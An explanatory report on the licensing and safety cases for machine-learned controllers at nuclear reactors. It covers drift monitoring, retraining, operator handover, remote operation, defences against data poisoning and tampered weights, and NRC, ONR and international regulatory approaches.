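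The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift from model drift. In data drift, the plant's operating data stop resembling the training data, as they might if a new data centre made demand swing more often. Model drift means that the model no longer represents the process it describes, as might happen if a change in the fuel altered how strongly a control rod affects power.

The earlier proof shows that power settles if the rod's real strength is between 80 and 120 per cent of its modelled value. If the rod starts at its modelled strength and burnup raises that by one percentage point a month, the proof stops covering the plant after 20 months. The controller would probably still work, but the owner could no longer use the proof to show that it does.

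### What to monitor

The owner has to monitor the assumptions behind the case as well as the controller's performance. For example, if a power detector drifts, the controller keeps the faulty reading on schedule while the actual power departs from the schedule, so a log of how closely measured power follows the schedule can't reveal the fault.

| Change | What it weakens | What to measure | Example of a trigger for review |
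|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burns up | Proofs and tests that assume a certain rod strength | Change in power after each rod movement | Rod strength passes 115 per cent of its modelled value |
| A detector drifts | Every claim about real power | Detector reading against the heat carried away by the coolant | They differ by more than 1 per cent |
| Technicians replace a rod drive | Tests that assume a certain delay | Time from command to movement | Any replacement |
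| Grid demand changes | Failure rates that assume a certain mix of disturbances | How often each kind of disturbance occurs | One kind becomes twice as common |

Occasional spot checks may not be enough. *Toward Developing Machine-Learning-Aided Tools for the Thermomechanical Monitoring of Nuclear Reactor Components* (2025) reports tests of a temperature-predicting network at 14 levels of fuel burnup. Its scores ranged from 0.905 to 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match, with no steady trend. It scored 0.976 at a burnup of about 10 megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium but only 0.915 at about 15, so an owner who checked it only at the lower burnup could have missed the drop.

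A running total can reveal a small, steady drift that no single reading would show. After each rod movement, the monitoring program calculates

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − allowance)

where the deviation is how far the measured power ended up above the predicted power. Suppose the allowance is 0.2 percentage points and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. A steady deviation of 0.3 points adds 0.1 each time and triggers the alarm after 30 movements. A sudden deviation of 1.2 points triggers it after three. Random scatter around zero mostly pulls the total back to zero. A second total is needed for power that ends up too low.

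The safeguard's log also gives early warning. The safeguard may correct a few commands every month, whereas demands on the protection system should come only once in ten years, which is far too long to wait. Suppose the safeguard normally corrects two commands a month and then corrects eight in one month. If the corrections were independent and their rate had not changed, eight or more would occur in only about one month in 900.

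Each trigger also needs an action. When rod strength passes 115 per cent, engineers could review the case while the controller keeps running. At 120 per cent the plant should switch to its conventional backup, because the proof no longer applies. The run-time coverage test described earlier can catch unfamiliar states, but not a faulty detector whose readings look familiar.

### When an update creates a new controller

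Retraining can correct for drift, but CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that it can also introduce new biases or make the network fit the new data too closely. Because retraining can change the network's response to any input, the owner should treat the retrained network as a new controller, although some of the old evidence still applies.

| Change | Evidence the owner can keep | Evidence the owner has to redo |
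|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating a detector | Everything about the network | The check on that detector |
| Changing a limit in the safeguard | Proofs and tests of the network alone | Proofs of the safeguard, and tests of the two together |
| New weights from the same training procedure | The hazard analysis and the protection system's reliability analysis | Proofs, simulated tests and the count of failure-free operation |
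| A new input, or authority over a second rod | The reliability of the protection system against ordinary faults | Everything from the hazard analysis onwards |

If the owner is retraining because the plant has changed, the simulator needs correcting and checking first. Otherwise the new network will learn to control the plant as it was before the change.

Computers can repeat the proofs and simulated tests with fairly little effort, but operating experience accumulates only in real time, and retraining restarts the count. If the owner retrains the network at every refuelling, perhaps every 18 months, a single plant would never complete the 4.6 demand-free years calculated earlier. Four identical plants together could complete them in about 14 months. It may be better to train the network on the whole fuel cycle at the start, by varying the rod's strength in the simulator, and then leave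 it unchanged.

An owner who needs to update the controller can repeat the stages of the first installation, from shadow mode to full authority, at one plant before sending the update to others. Before each stage, the owner should write down which results would stop it.

The owner also needs a way to reverse the update. The old weights, input scaling, software and safeguard limits should be archived together and restored together, because restoring the weights alone can leave them mismatched with the new software. For example, if the old network expects full power as 1 and the updated software supplies it as 100, the input will be 100 times too large. Even a complete restoration may leave the network out of date, because the plant change that prompted the update is still there. It is therefore usually safer to switch to the conventional backup first.

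### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

A network that keeps learning in service could adapt to changes in the plant without waiting for an update. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes the central difficulty as a trade-off between stability (keeping performance on earlier data) and plasticity (learning from new data). For example, a load-following controller that learned from six months of steady full power might become worse at half power.

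*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) compared frozen and adapting networks using records from a test loop in South Korea. The loop has the main components of a pressurised water reactor but uses a heater instead of nuclear fuel. The networks used the last 60 seconds of measurements to forecast the next ten, but didn't control anything.

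The first network learned from records of normal operation, power reductions and a simulated loss of electricity. It then had to forecast two unfamiliar runs. In one, the experimenters inserted a heat pipe that removed heat by a new route, and in the other, power and flow followed a new schedule.

The adapting versions could change only under fixed rules. Four warnings in a row allowed a small adjustment to the network, and larger or longer-lasting errors started the training of replacements in the background. A replacement took over only if it reduced the average error without making the largest errors worse. The rules also required a wait after each change so that its effect could show before the next. In the most elaborate version, five AI agents reviewed the evidence at every step and recommended actions, but they could not override the rules.

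| Version | Average error | Share of forecasts above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled retraining in the background | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Fixed rules | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Scheduled retraining, fixed rules and five AI agents | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The frozen network's average error on its original training records was 2.91, so its error more than doubled in the new conditions. This is good evidence that a frozen network performs worse when conditions change. The evidence for any particular remedy is weaker, because each version had only six runs and the results of the adapting versions overlapped too much to rank them. Even the best version was above the warning level more than a third of the time.

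The average also combines temperatures, pressures and flows, so it could improve while the temperature that limits the reactor got worse. Lim and colleagues found that forecasts of some quantities deteriorated. They also switched off the rule that would have restored an older network after persistent large errors, which a reactor owner would most want tested.

The method would be harder to apply to a controller. A program can compare a candidate network's forecast with what the plant did ten seconds later, while the current network stays in use. The same comparison doesn't work for a candidate controller, for the same reason that shadow mode is weak evidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence for updating a digital twin than for letting a controller rewrite itself.

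Lim and colleagues warn that aggressive learning can amplify sensor faults, because the network adapts to the faulty readings. For an unattended reactor, the safety case is much easier to defend if the network is frozen and updated only occasionally, after full testing.

### One network across a fleet

Plants can pool their operating time only if they run the same network, but then they also share its flaws. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that using the same AI system at several reactor sites could lead to common-cause failures.

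Suppose a company runs 20 microreactors, and the controller at each one causes a demand on the protection system about once every ten years. If the causes are independent, the company deals with about two demands a year, at different times. If one flaw causes them all, and the same grid disturbance or calendar date triggers it everywhere, the company deals with 20 on the same day once every ten years. The average rate is the same in both cases, so each plant's safety case could be correct. But the company may have enough staff to restart only one or two reactors at a time, and if each reactor supplies five megawatts to the same grid, the shared flaw would cut 100 megawatts at once.

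Installing updates plant by plant reduces this risk, but a trial at the first plants can still miss a flaw. Suppose an update has a flaw that appears about once a year at each plant. A three-month trial has a 22 per cent chance of revealing it at one plant and a 63 per cent chance if run at four plants. A summer trial would miss a flaw that appears only in winter.

The company could train a different network for each plant, but networks that learn from the same simulator can share its errors, and each network would need its own proofs and tests. Networks that kept learning would gradually diverge, but then the plants could no longer pool their evidence. A conventional backup with a different design gives more independence for less work.

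### Handing control to a person

Many cases for automation rely on a person taking over when the automation can't handle a situation. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), make this handover the main test, arguing that high automation is acceptable only if control can pass between AI and people, in either direction, with acceptable risk.

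Their example, from Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States in 2010, involves ordinary automation. A transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control was not properly completed, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

Mascherona and colleagues used STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, to list ways a transfer can go wrong. The machine may fail to detect that it needs help or request it too late. The person may take over without understanding the plant's state, fail to complete the takeover, or hand control back while the fault is still present. The owner has to remove the causes, follow established good practice, add safety margins for unidentified causes, and calculate the risk if required.

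This gives the owner a useful list but no measure of how safe a transfer is, and Mascherona and colleagues have not yet applied it to a real plant. Their conclusion that automation should support human judgement rather than replace it is weak evidence against unattended plants, because they ruled out fully autonomous operation at the start. Their test still applies to any unattended plant whose case relies on a remote operator or a visiting technician.

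To prevent some of these failures, the controller or its backup should be designed to keep control until the person confirms the takeover, so that the system is never left without control. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that the owner must decide when and how the AI gets control back.

### Operators who rarely operate

The better a controller works, the less practice its operators get. If five operators take turns at one control-room position and someone has to take over from the controller once in ten years, each operator would do so about once in 50 years.

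People who only watch a reliable machine also become slower to understand it when it fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link it to complacency and declining vigilance. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that such operators may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

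In 2009, for example, the automatic system on Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause, and that guidelines now recommend that pilots practise manual flying regularly.

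In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC specialists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) recommend regular training and realistic simulation for reactor operators too. They expect the pattern of long quiet periods followed by sudden bursts of demanding work to be more pronounced at advanced reactors. Simulator practice can preserve skills, but it can't ensure that an operator is paying attention when a real failure occurs.

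### Supervising several reactors from a distance

Remote operators have the same problems and some new ones. They can't hear a pump or smell smoke, so they depend on what the sensors and cameras send them. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, distinguishes remotely controlled sites that have a complete local control room from those that don't. With a local room, people on site can take over, but even small differences in colours or terms between the local and remote displays could mislead them during the transfer. Without one, the site may have only a panel for shutting the reactor down, and perhaps nobody there to use it.

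Supervising several reactors adds to the workload. Hughes Green and colleagues cite studies of remote air traffic control and shipping in which people responsible for several locations faced significant challenges. *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* points out that identical reactors also make it easier to work on the wrong one.

Suppose one operator supervises ten reactors, and each needs ten minutes of attention once a day at a random time. While the operator deals with one, there is about a 6 per cent chance that another will start to need attention. That may be manageable, but a storm or a faulty update could make all ten need attention at once, and the last would wait an hour and a half. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) warns that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption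 that small reactors need fewer operators.

Remote operators may also have very limited controls. Oncken and Eggers (2026), in *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor*, sort remote operation into five classes:

1. Monitoring only.
2. Sending commands from a fixed, approved list.
3. Controlling systems with no safety role.
4. Controlling systems that are important to safety.
5. Controlling safety-related systems, the most tightly protected group.

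MARVEL is a microreactor under construction at Idaho National Laboratory that will produce about 20 kilowatts of electricity. Site restrictions will probably prevent any outside computer from connecting digitally to its control system, so Oncken and Eggers think only class 2 may be possible, over an analogue link from elsewhere on the laboratory's network. Class 3 might also have been possible if MARVEL's designers had planned for remote operation from the start.

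### What a takeover is worth when there are seconds to act

An operator's takeover helps only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the plant can no longer recover

In the Simplex example, power is at 104 per cent and rising by 2 percentage points per second. The backup can keep it below 110 per cent only if it acts before power reaches 106, which is one second away and too soon for any operator to respond. In an event as fast as the one at Arkansas Nuclear One, an alert operator at the controls might act in time, but someone supervising ten reactors over a data link probably wouldn't. When a detector drifts over several weeks, even a technician who has to travel to the site can help.

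The same operator can therefore reduce risk greatly in one part of a safety case and not at all in another. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake once a year and the owner assumes that operators correct nine out of ten. The owner would then claim one demand on the protection system every ten years. If the mistakes develop too quickly for anyone to intervene, the real rate is one a year, ten times the claimed rate.

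The NRC staff were still considering whether safety analyses should credit remote operators' actions when Hughes Green and colleagues wrote their paper. They noted that losing the remote link could be a safety concern if the plant needs an operator to act. For fast events, the owner should give operators no credit and rely on the automatic backup and protection system. Morrow and Hughes Green observe that expecting people to step in during unforeseen events creates very different problems from giving them only a basic shutdown control. The shutdown role is much easier to prepare for.

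Grid operators don't have that simple option, and a dispatcher can't take over thousands of batteries by hand in the seconds after a generator fails.

### Security as part of the case

An attacker can invalidate a safety case that is correct for accidental faults. The owner may calculate that two detectors will fail in the same way once in a million years, but someone who can alter both readings can produce the same effect at any time. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider the security challenges of AI at least as significant as those of existing software, partly because many AI systems contain data and software from outside sources.

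Corrupted training data can teach a network a wrong response to a rare condition that ordinary tests seldom include. Falsified measurements can cause errors in a sound network and in any safeguard that reads the same sensors. A compromised update can replace the network, so that the owner's proofs no longer apply to the controller in use.

The last of these is the easiest to guard against. The owner can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the verified file, and set the plant's computer to reject any file that doesn't match. The fingerprint also needs protection, and checking it can't detect whether someone corrupted the data before training began.

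In a symposium presentation, Yockey (2023) recommends backing up saved models and comparing them between training sessions. The comparison would expose tampering with a frozen network. Authorised retraining changes nearly every weight, so the owner then has to compare how the old and new networks respond and repeat the proofs.

Yockey (2023), in *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems*, used two test beds to study attacks on learned reactor control. One was entirely simulated, and the other combined a more detailed reactor simulator with live data from an industrial controller. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* describes the control system, which had four digital twins. Two of them predicted malfunctions and chose control actions for the whole plant, and the other two tracked individual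 components.

In *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, the researchers built the system twice, once with conventional machine learning and once with a tool that automates much of the design. They made 18 attacks on the training data, the live measurements and the models themselves, covering three twins in each version. They rated the likelihood and impact of each kind of attack in words instead of numbers. Both versions were similarly resilient, and the researchers concluded that neither method is inherently more secure.

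One example of each method is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The study does suggest that an owner shouldn't expect an automated design tool to provide security. It doesn't give a probability of successful attack for use in a safety case, and such a figure would mean little because attackers change their methods.

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates four machine-learning methods for detecting cyberattacks. The tests covered 15 attack scenarios, each at five levels of severity, and used operating data from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. A detector has to distinguish an attack from ordinary drift, since both can make readings move slowly away from their expected values. A network that keeps learning makes this harder, because it may adapt to the false readings and remove the difference that would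 have raised the alarm.

Security also conflicts with letting a remote operator take over, because an intruder might send any command that the operator can. A short list of approved commands, as in the MARVEL proposal, limits what either the operator or an intruder can do.

US guidance on these questions is at an early stage. The NRC expects that AI and autonomous control may need new cybersecurity guidance and a new technical basis for it. On 5 May 2026 it invited bids for a research contract on the subject, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Cybersecurity of Novel Technology Implementations* (2026). Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* reported that the contractor will list current and planned uses of AI at nuclear plants, analyse the risks and identify gaps in the NRC's existing cybersecurity guide. The contractor will also draft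 a framework for assessing AI systems. The contract is capped at $250,000, which suits a review of existing knowledge better than new attack experiments on reactor equipment.

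## Presenting the evidence to a regulator

An owner can't run the reactor until a regulator accepts the safety case. In the United States, the NRC writes detailed rules and applicants show that they meet them. In the United Kingdom, the law sets broader goals, and operators argue in their own safety cases that they have met them.

### Rules in the United States and arguments in Britain

Applicants to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can follow its regulatory guides or justify a different way to comply with its rules. No guide exists for learned controllers, so an applicant with such a controller has to propose both the evidence and the standard for judging it.

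The owner of an existing US plant can make a change without asking the NRC first only if it passes eight tests. A change fails one of these tests if it could make important equipment malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed before. A learned controller that moves a control rod could easily fail that test, because it might produce sequences of rod movements that the original analysis doesn't cover. The owner would then need a licence amendment.

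The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule, states that existing regulations don't permit a plant to change its output automatically in response to outside signals. This restriction applies to the load-following controller if it takes its instructions directly from the grid, as it would to a conventional controller that did the same.

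The standard conditions of a British nuclear site licence require the operator to produce safety cases, review them periodically and control changes to the plant, with closer scrutiny for changes that matter more to safety. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examine samples of the safety case, guided by published safety assessment principles.

A British operator can present a new kind of argument without waiting for a rule that mentions it, but is less sure beforehand how much evidence will be enough. An American applicant has more certainty about this once guidance exists, but very little before then. Dennis, an NRC data scientist, told a workshop in September 2025 that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. He recommended that applicants meet the NRC and share draft reports before applying.

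Grid owners usually don't go through either process, because no agency licenses each voltage controller before use. The owner of a learned controller therefore has no agency approval to rely on and may have to pay for an independent review.

### What guidance the NRC plans for AI

After the 2024 gap assessment, an NRC staff working group considered nine ways to provide guidance on AI. Dennis reported that the group preferred five of them.

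| Option | Staff view | What the owner of a learned controller would get |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Preferred | Detailed background, but no binding requirements |
| Research information letter | Preferred | A summary of the NRC's research findings |
| Interim staff guidance | Preferred | An idea of what reviewers will ask |
| Staff desk guide | Preferred | Little direct help, because it is for NRC staff |
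| One regulatory guide covering all uses of AI | Preferred | A method that the NRC accepts in advance |
| Revising existing guides one by one | Less desirable | Answers scattered across up to 71 guides |
| Relying on consensus AI standards | Less desirable | Professional societies' standards, which don't readily address the gaps |
| No change | Less desirable | A fresh argument for each application |
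| New rulemaking | Less desirable | Binding requirements, after a long process |

The group based these preferences on the known uses of AI in the nuclear industry and the maturity of the technology. Its reluctance to write new rules is reasonable, because rules written now could lock in requirements for methods that are still changing. But an owner could learn which evidence the NRC accepts only from the single regulatory guide. The group recommended choosing the type of document separately for each subject area, starting with areas where AI will affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. Reactor control was not among its examples, so guidance on control may take longer.

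The NRC has some experience with machine learning. Dennis cites two reviews from the 2000s about software that checks sensors while a plant is operating. The software learns how the plant's readings normally vary together and estimates what each sensor should show. If a pressure sensor consistently reads higher than the estimate, it has probably drifted and needs recalibrating.

These reviews are a useful precedent for judging a model's uncertainty and training data, but a weak one for approving a controller. A technician can check a suspect sensor against a reference instrument before anyone acts on the software's estimate, but a controller that makes a mistake moves the rod immediately, which changes later readings.

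In a newer study, researchers from the NRC and from Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories carried out a tabletop exercise on ways to analyse and evaluate a machine-learning system that monitors the condition of equipment. They presented preliminary work in September 2025 and a draft report in March 2026, according to the agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC intends the final report to offer ways of evaluating several uses of AI.

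The NRC held its seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026, with regulatory considerations on the agenda. As of early November, the NRC's summary page, *Super Intelligence* (2026), gave no conclusions from the workshop. Neither the tabletop study nor the workshop has yet led to published acceptance criteria for a learned controller.

### Part 53 and the proposed Part 57

The NRC has moved faster on rules for new reactors. Part 53, an optional licensing framework for any type of reactor, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the US industry's trade association. Because the framework relies on risk analysis, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond advises applicants to start their risk models and safety cases early, in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. For a learned controller, that means estimating, before the design is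 complete, how often it might cause a demand on the protection system.

Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026, goes further towards unattended operation. It would cover microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would have similarly small consequences.

| Subject | What the NRC proposes | Effect on a plant with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A bounding accident gives nobody in the unrestricted area more than 1 rem, and the reactor holds at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium | The accident analysis must cover anything the controller can do |
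| Remote and autonomous operation | Applicants may specify features for operating from off site and for performing operations and safety functions autonomously | Unattended control becomes possible in principle |
| Load following | Allowed if automatic controls, automatic protection or a qualified person ready to intervene keeps output demands from endangering the reactor | A conventional protection system could provide the required assurance |
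| Staffing | The owner proposes a plan, supported by human-factors analysis, for NRC approval | No fixed minimum crew, but later changes to the plan need a licence amendment |
| Operators | Only licensed people may operate the controls | Someone must stay qualified even if the controller runs for years without help |
| Displays and controls | Operators must be able to assess the plant and shut it down immediately | A remote operator needs a dependable link |
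| Cybersecurity | Protection in proportion to the consequences of an attack | The analysis should include altered weights and false readings |

One rem, a unit of radiation dose, is about what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The NRC would call a plant "operator-independent" if it stays within the dose limit without operator action. The owner of such a plant would train and examine its operators under a programme overseen by the NRC, which would not test each person itself. The proposal also includes a fuel-inventory rule for plants with nobody on site.

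In explaining these provisions, the NRC doesn't distinguish learned controllers from other automatic ones. It sets no separate test for training data, simulators or retraining. It calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asks the public whether to allow it and what additional requirements it might need. Part 57 would remove much of the staffing obstacle described earlier, but it wouldn't include guidance for the owner on how to justify a neural network.

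Part 57 also gives applicants freedoms that could weaken the evidence for a learned controller. They could propose their own definition of "safety-related" and choose an industry-approved quality assurance programme in place of the NRC's usual requirements. For ordinary equipment, quality assurance covers records such as material certificates and inspection reports. For a learned controller, it also has to establish which data, simulator and training run produced the installed weights, because reviewers can't work that out from the weights. An owner using Part 57 should commit to keeping records of the data, simulator and training run even if the chosen programme doesn't mention them.

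An executive order required the NRC to issue the final Part 57 rule by 23 November 2026. On 22 October, the NRC described a different rule as the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under that order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026), so Part 57 was still a proposal then. Applicants should check the final text before relying on any provision in the table.

### The dispute over faster licensing

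The same order, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, directs the NRC to decide on any new reactor application within 18 months. Under Part 57, the NRC expects to be able to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. In the summer, the NRC released a 553-page proposal for further changes, described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

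In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to supply power for AI and justifying this with fears of an AI arms race. It also objects to using AI to write licensing documents faster, because the value of an application lies in the safety analysis behind it. This objection and Bloomfield's warning about software-written cases apply especially to a learned controller, because its owner might understand neither the network nor the safety case for it.

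The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, has also raised concerns about Part 57, including its breadth, according to a participant quoted in the NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), a summary of a public meeting. NuScale's reactor module and X-energy's Xe-100 would qualify under the fuel limit, though they would still have to meet the dose limit. Each produces around 80 megawatts of electricity, far more than the few megawatts that most people associate with the word "microreactor".

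Another participant asked how the NRC had concluded that 90 per cent of the rule's cost savings come from quality assurance. The NRC puts the total savings at between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. If the 90 per cent figure is right, most of the savings would come from relaxing the kind of record-keeping that a learned controller needs most.

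Supporters reply that the existing rules suit older reactors. NRC chairman Ho Nieh described Part 53 as "removing the friction in legacy frameworks", according to ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, and argued that engineers now know more about reactors and have better tools for evaluating safety. *Part 57*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, makes the most developed argument for lighter rules. It points out that regulators have long treated university reactors differently from large power stations because the hazards differ. If a small reactor can't seriously harm anyone beyond its boundary, applying the rules for a large one adds cost without making the public much safer.

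The Breakthrough Institute is more cautious about autonomy. It says remote and autonomous operation may remove some human errors but create other kinds of failure, and it asks what will replace the inspectors who work full-time at large plants. It also wants the NRC to explain how an owner will show, throughout the reactor's life, that safety doesn't depend on operators. Supporting lighter regulation of small reactors therefore doesn't imply accepting learned controllers with less evidence.

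The missing criteria threaten safety more than the deadlines do. A reviewer can assess a complete case in a few months if both sides know what it should contain. The NRC estimates 6 to 12 months, assuming that reviewers won't need to ask for more information, but they probably will for the first learned controller. The deadline would then put pressure on the NRC to accept weak evidence or on the applicant to withdraw the controller. An owner could avoid both by licensing the reactor with a conventional controller and applying to add the learned one later.

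### Britain, Canada and international work

ONR has studied AI for longer than most regulators but has not approved a learned controller. The 2021 research report described earlier recommended that ONR build an AI framework on its existing principles, develop a data strategy, engage with standards bodies and help industry build its skills. It also included an illustrative scale of how hard AI systems are to assure. Except where it stated otherwise, the report assumed that training ends before the system enters service.

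ONR's later sandbox project let developers discuss trial cases with the regulator before making a formal application. Its two image-interpretation cases gave ONR practice in questioning training data and test results but not in judging a control loop. The Nuclear Institute's *AI4Nuclear* invited members to a workshop on an AI strategy for the UK nuclear sector, intended to inform government policy.

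Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, set out its views in the 2024 joint paper with ONR and the NRC. Like ONR, the commission lets applicants propose their own way of meeting a safety objective if they can justify it. The paper advises looking for reliability in the surrounding architecture. This gives applicants in all three countries a common starting point, but it does not require any of the regulators to accept a particular design.

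The IAEA doesn't license reactors, so an owner who follows its published advice on AI still has to persuade a national regulator. The Chinese plant design described earlier offers little precedent, because its emergency and management AI systems only give advice.

The broadest international exercise so far is the RegLab project of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Regulators, plant operators and technology companies wrote a mock case for a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The case covered safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and the participants examined it over two workshops. The OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists the Canadian, French, Japanese, Spanish, UK and US regulators among the project's supporters.

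Participants concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output isn't enough when the safety implications are high. The system still needs defence in depth, and its justifications should be quantifiable and open to audit. This conclusion is well founded, because an explanation doesn't prevent a fault from causing harm. If detector A is faulty, an explanation might show that the controller withdrew the rod because detector A read low, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop the rod from moving.

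Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes some of the protections that participants suggested, including checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model and setting tight boundaries so that the system can't operate outside the conditions it was trained on. Participants also saw a legal difficulty in sending a regulator live data from a plant, because people might then hold the regulator partly responsible for what happens there.

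The exercise is good evidence of what regulators worry about, but it doesn't show that any of them would approve a real system. Its report recommends further work on how to verify AI and what the practical limits on its use should be. Until that work is done, an owner has to choose which parts of the design to ask the regulator to rely on.

### Giving credit only to the safeguards

In a safety case, "taking credit" for a component means counting on it to work. The most cautious owner takes no credit for the network and assumes it will sometimes give the worst command the equipment can carry out. The regulator then reviews only the rod's speed limit, the run-time safeguard and the protection system, all of which engineers can assess by established methods.

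If the network gave a dangerous command once a week and the protection system were the only defence, that system could fail at most once in about 5.2 million demands to keep unprotected surges below one per 100,000 years. ONR's principles generally discourage claims better than one failure in 100,000 demands for systems whose parts could share a fault, so a safety case that relied on this figure would fail in Britain.

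A modest safeguard makes the claim achievable. If the safeguard misses one dangerous command in 500, then

52 commands per year × 1/500 = about 0.1 demands per year

The protection system then faces about one demand every ten years and must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the safeguard meets its target takes about 2,300 tests without a failure. The owner can check the weekly figure against the safeguard's log.

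This case is the easiest to defend because it would still hold if the network turned out to be much worse than its developers believed. However, it requires that the safeguard and the protection system fail independently and that the 2,300 tests resemble the network's real mistakes. It also works only for dangers that conventional equipment can recognise, such as a power surge.

### Starting where an accident would do little harm

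An owner could instead introduce learned control at reactors that can't release much radiation, which is the reasoning behind Part 57. A mistake in the safety case would then harm few people, and the reactors would provide operating experience that simulators can't.

The dose limit helps only if the accident analysis includes the controller's worst behaviour. If analysts assume that one rod withdraws by accident but the controller can move four, the actual dose may be higher than the calculated one. Owners should therefore restrict the controller's authority physically, for example by connecting it to only one rod drive.

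The risk also grows with the number of reactors. If 500 microreactors each have a controller-caused accident once in 100,000 years, the fleet has one about every 200 years. That may be acceptable for accidents with very small radiation doses, but the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would allow reactors inside population centres, where even a harmless release could lead to an evacuation and end public support for the technology.

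Success at small reactors is also limited evidence for large ones. A microreactor may shed its decay heat through its walls and need no pumps, so its controller doesn't have to handle the interactions between coolant flow, fuel temperature and xenon that make a large reactor difficult to control. The owner of a large plant could reuse the methods and perhaps the safeguard's design, but would need new proofs and tests of the network.

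### Increasing authority in stages

A regulator can also approve a controller one step at a time. It might first allow the controller to adjust power by two percentage points with an operator present, then to cover the full load-following range, and finally to run without anyone on site. Under Part 57 the last step would probably need a licence amendment, because it changes the approved staffing plan. The NRC could then review the results of the earlier steps before deciding on the amendment.

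Staged approval limits the harm from a bad decision and gives the regulator real operating data. Supporting the claim of less than one demand in ten years takes 46 reactor-years without a demand. Twenty identical microreactors could provide that in 2.3 years if none of their networks were retrained.

The main weakness is that an operator's presence can hide the controller's mistakes. Suppose the 46 years pass without a demand, but operators step in five times to prevent one. The record is evidence about unattended operation only if the owner counts those interventions as demands, and a record with five demands no longer supports the claim. Early stages also include few rare events, and a company that has paid for a control room it hopes to close has a strong incentive to move to the next stage quickly. The regulator should therefore approve the owner's stopping criteria in advance.

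Some of the early evidence may come from demonstration reactors. A US rule completed in October 2026 lets applicants under Parts 50 and 53 use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*. Applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A team that tested a learned controller on such a reactor could bring its results to the NRC, but would also have to explain how the commercial reactor responds differently to the same rod movement.

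### Giving credit to the network itself

The most ambitious owner asks the regulator to rely on the learned component. For the load-following controller, that reliance could be limited to a proven claim that the network never withdraws the rod while the detectors disagree. A regulator could reasonably accept this claim because an independent team can repeat the proof and nobody has to estimate a failure probability.

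It is much harder to get the regulator to accept a learned protection algorithm, or a network that estimates fuel temperature. Such a network might recognise a developing fault before any single measurement passes its limit. A plant without it may need wider margins and so produce less power. If regulators never give credit for this performance, developers have little reason to produce the evidence that would justify it.

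An owner can get much of the safety benefit without asking the regulator for credit, by installing the network as an additional alarm and leaving everything else in place. The owner needs credit only to remove another protection or run closer to a limit. When the RegLab participants considered AI that would justify running closer to the limits, they insisted on diverse, redundant barriers.

No regulator has published how much evidence it would require for direct credit. For now, an owner has a realistic chance of getting credit for narrow properties that a verifier can prove, but a poor chance for any claim that depends on the network selecting the right action in an accident.
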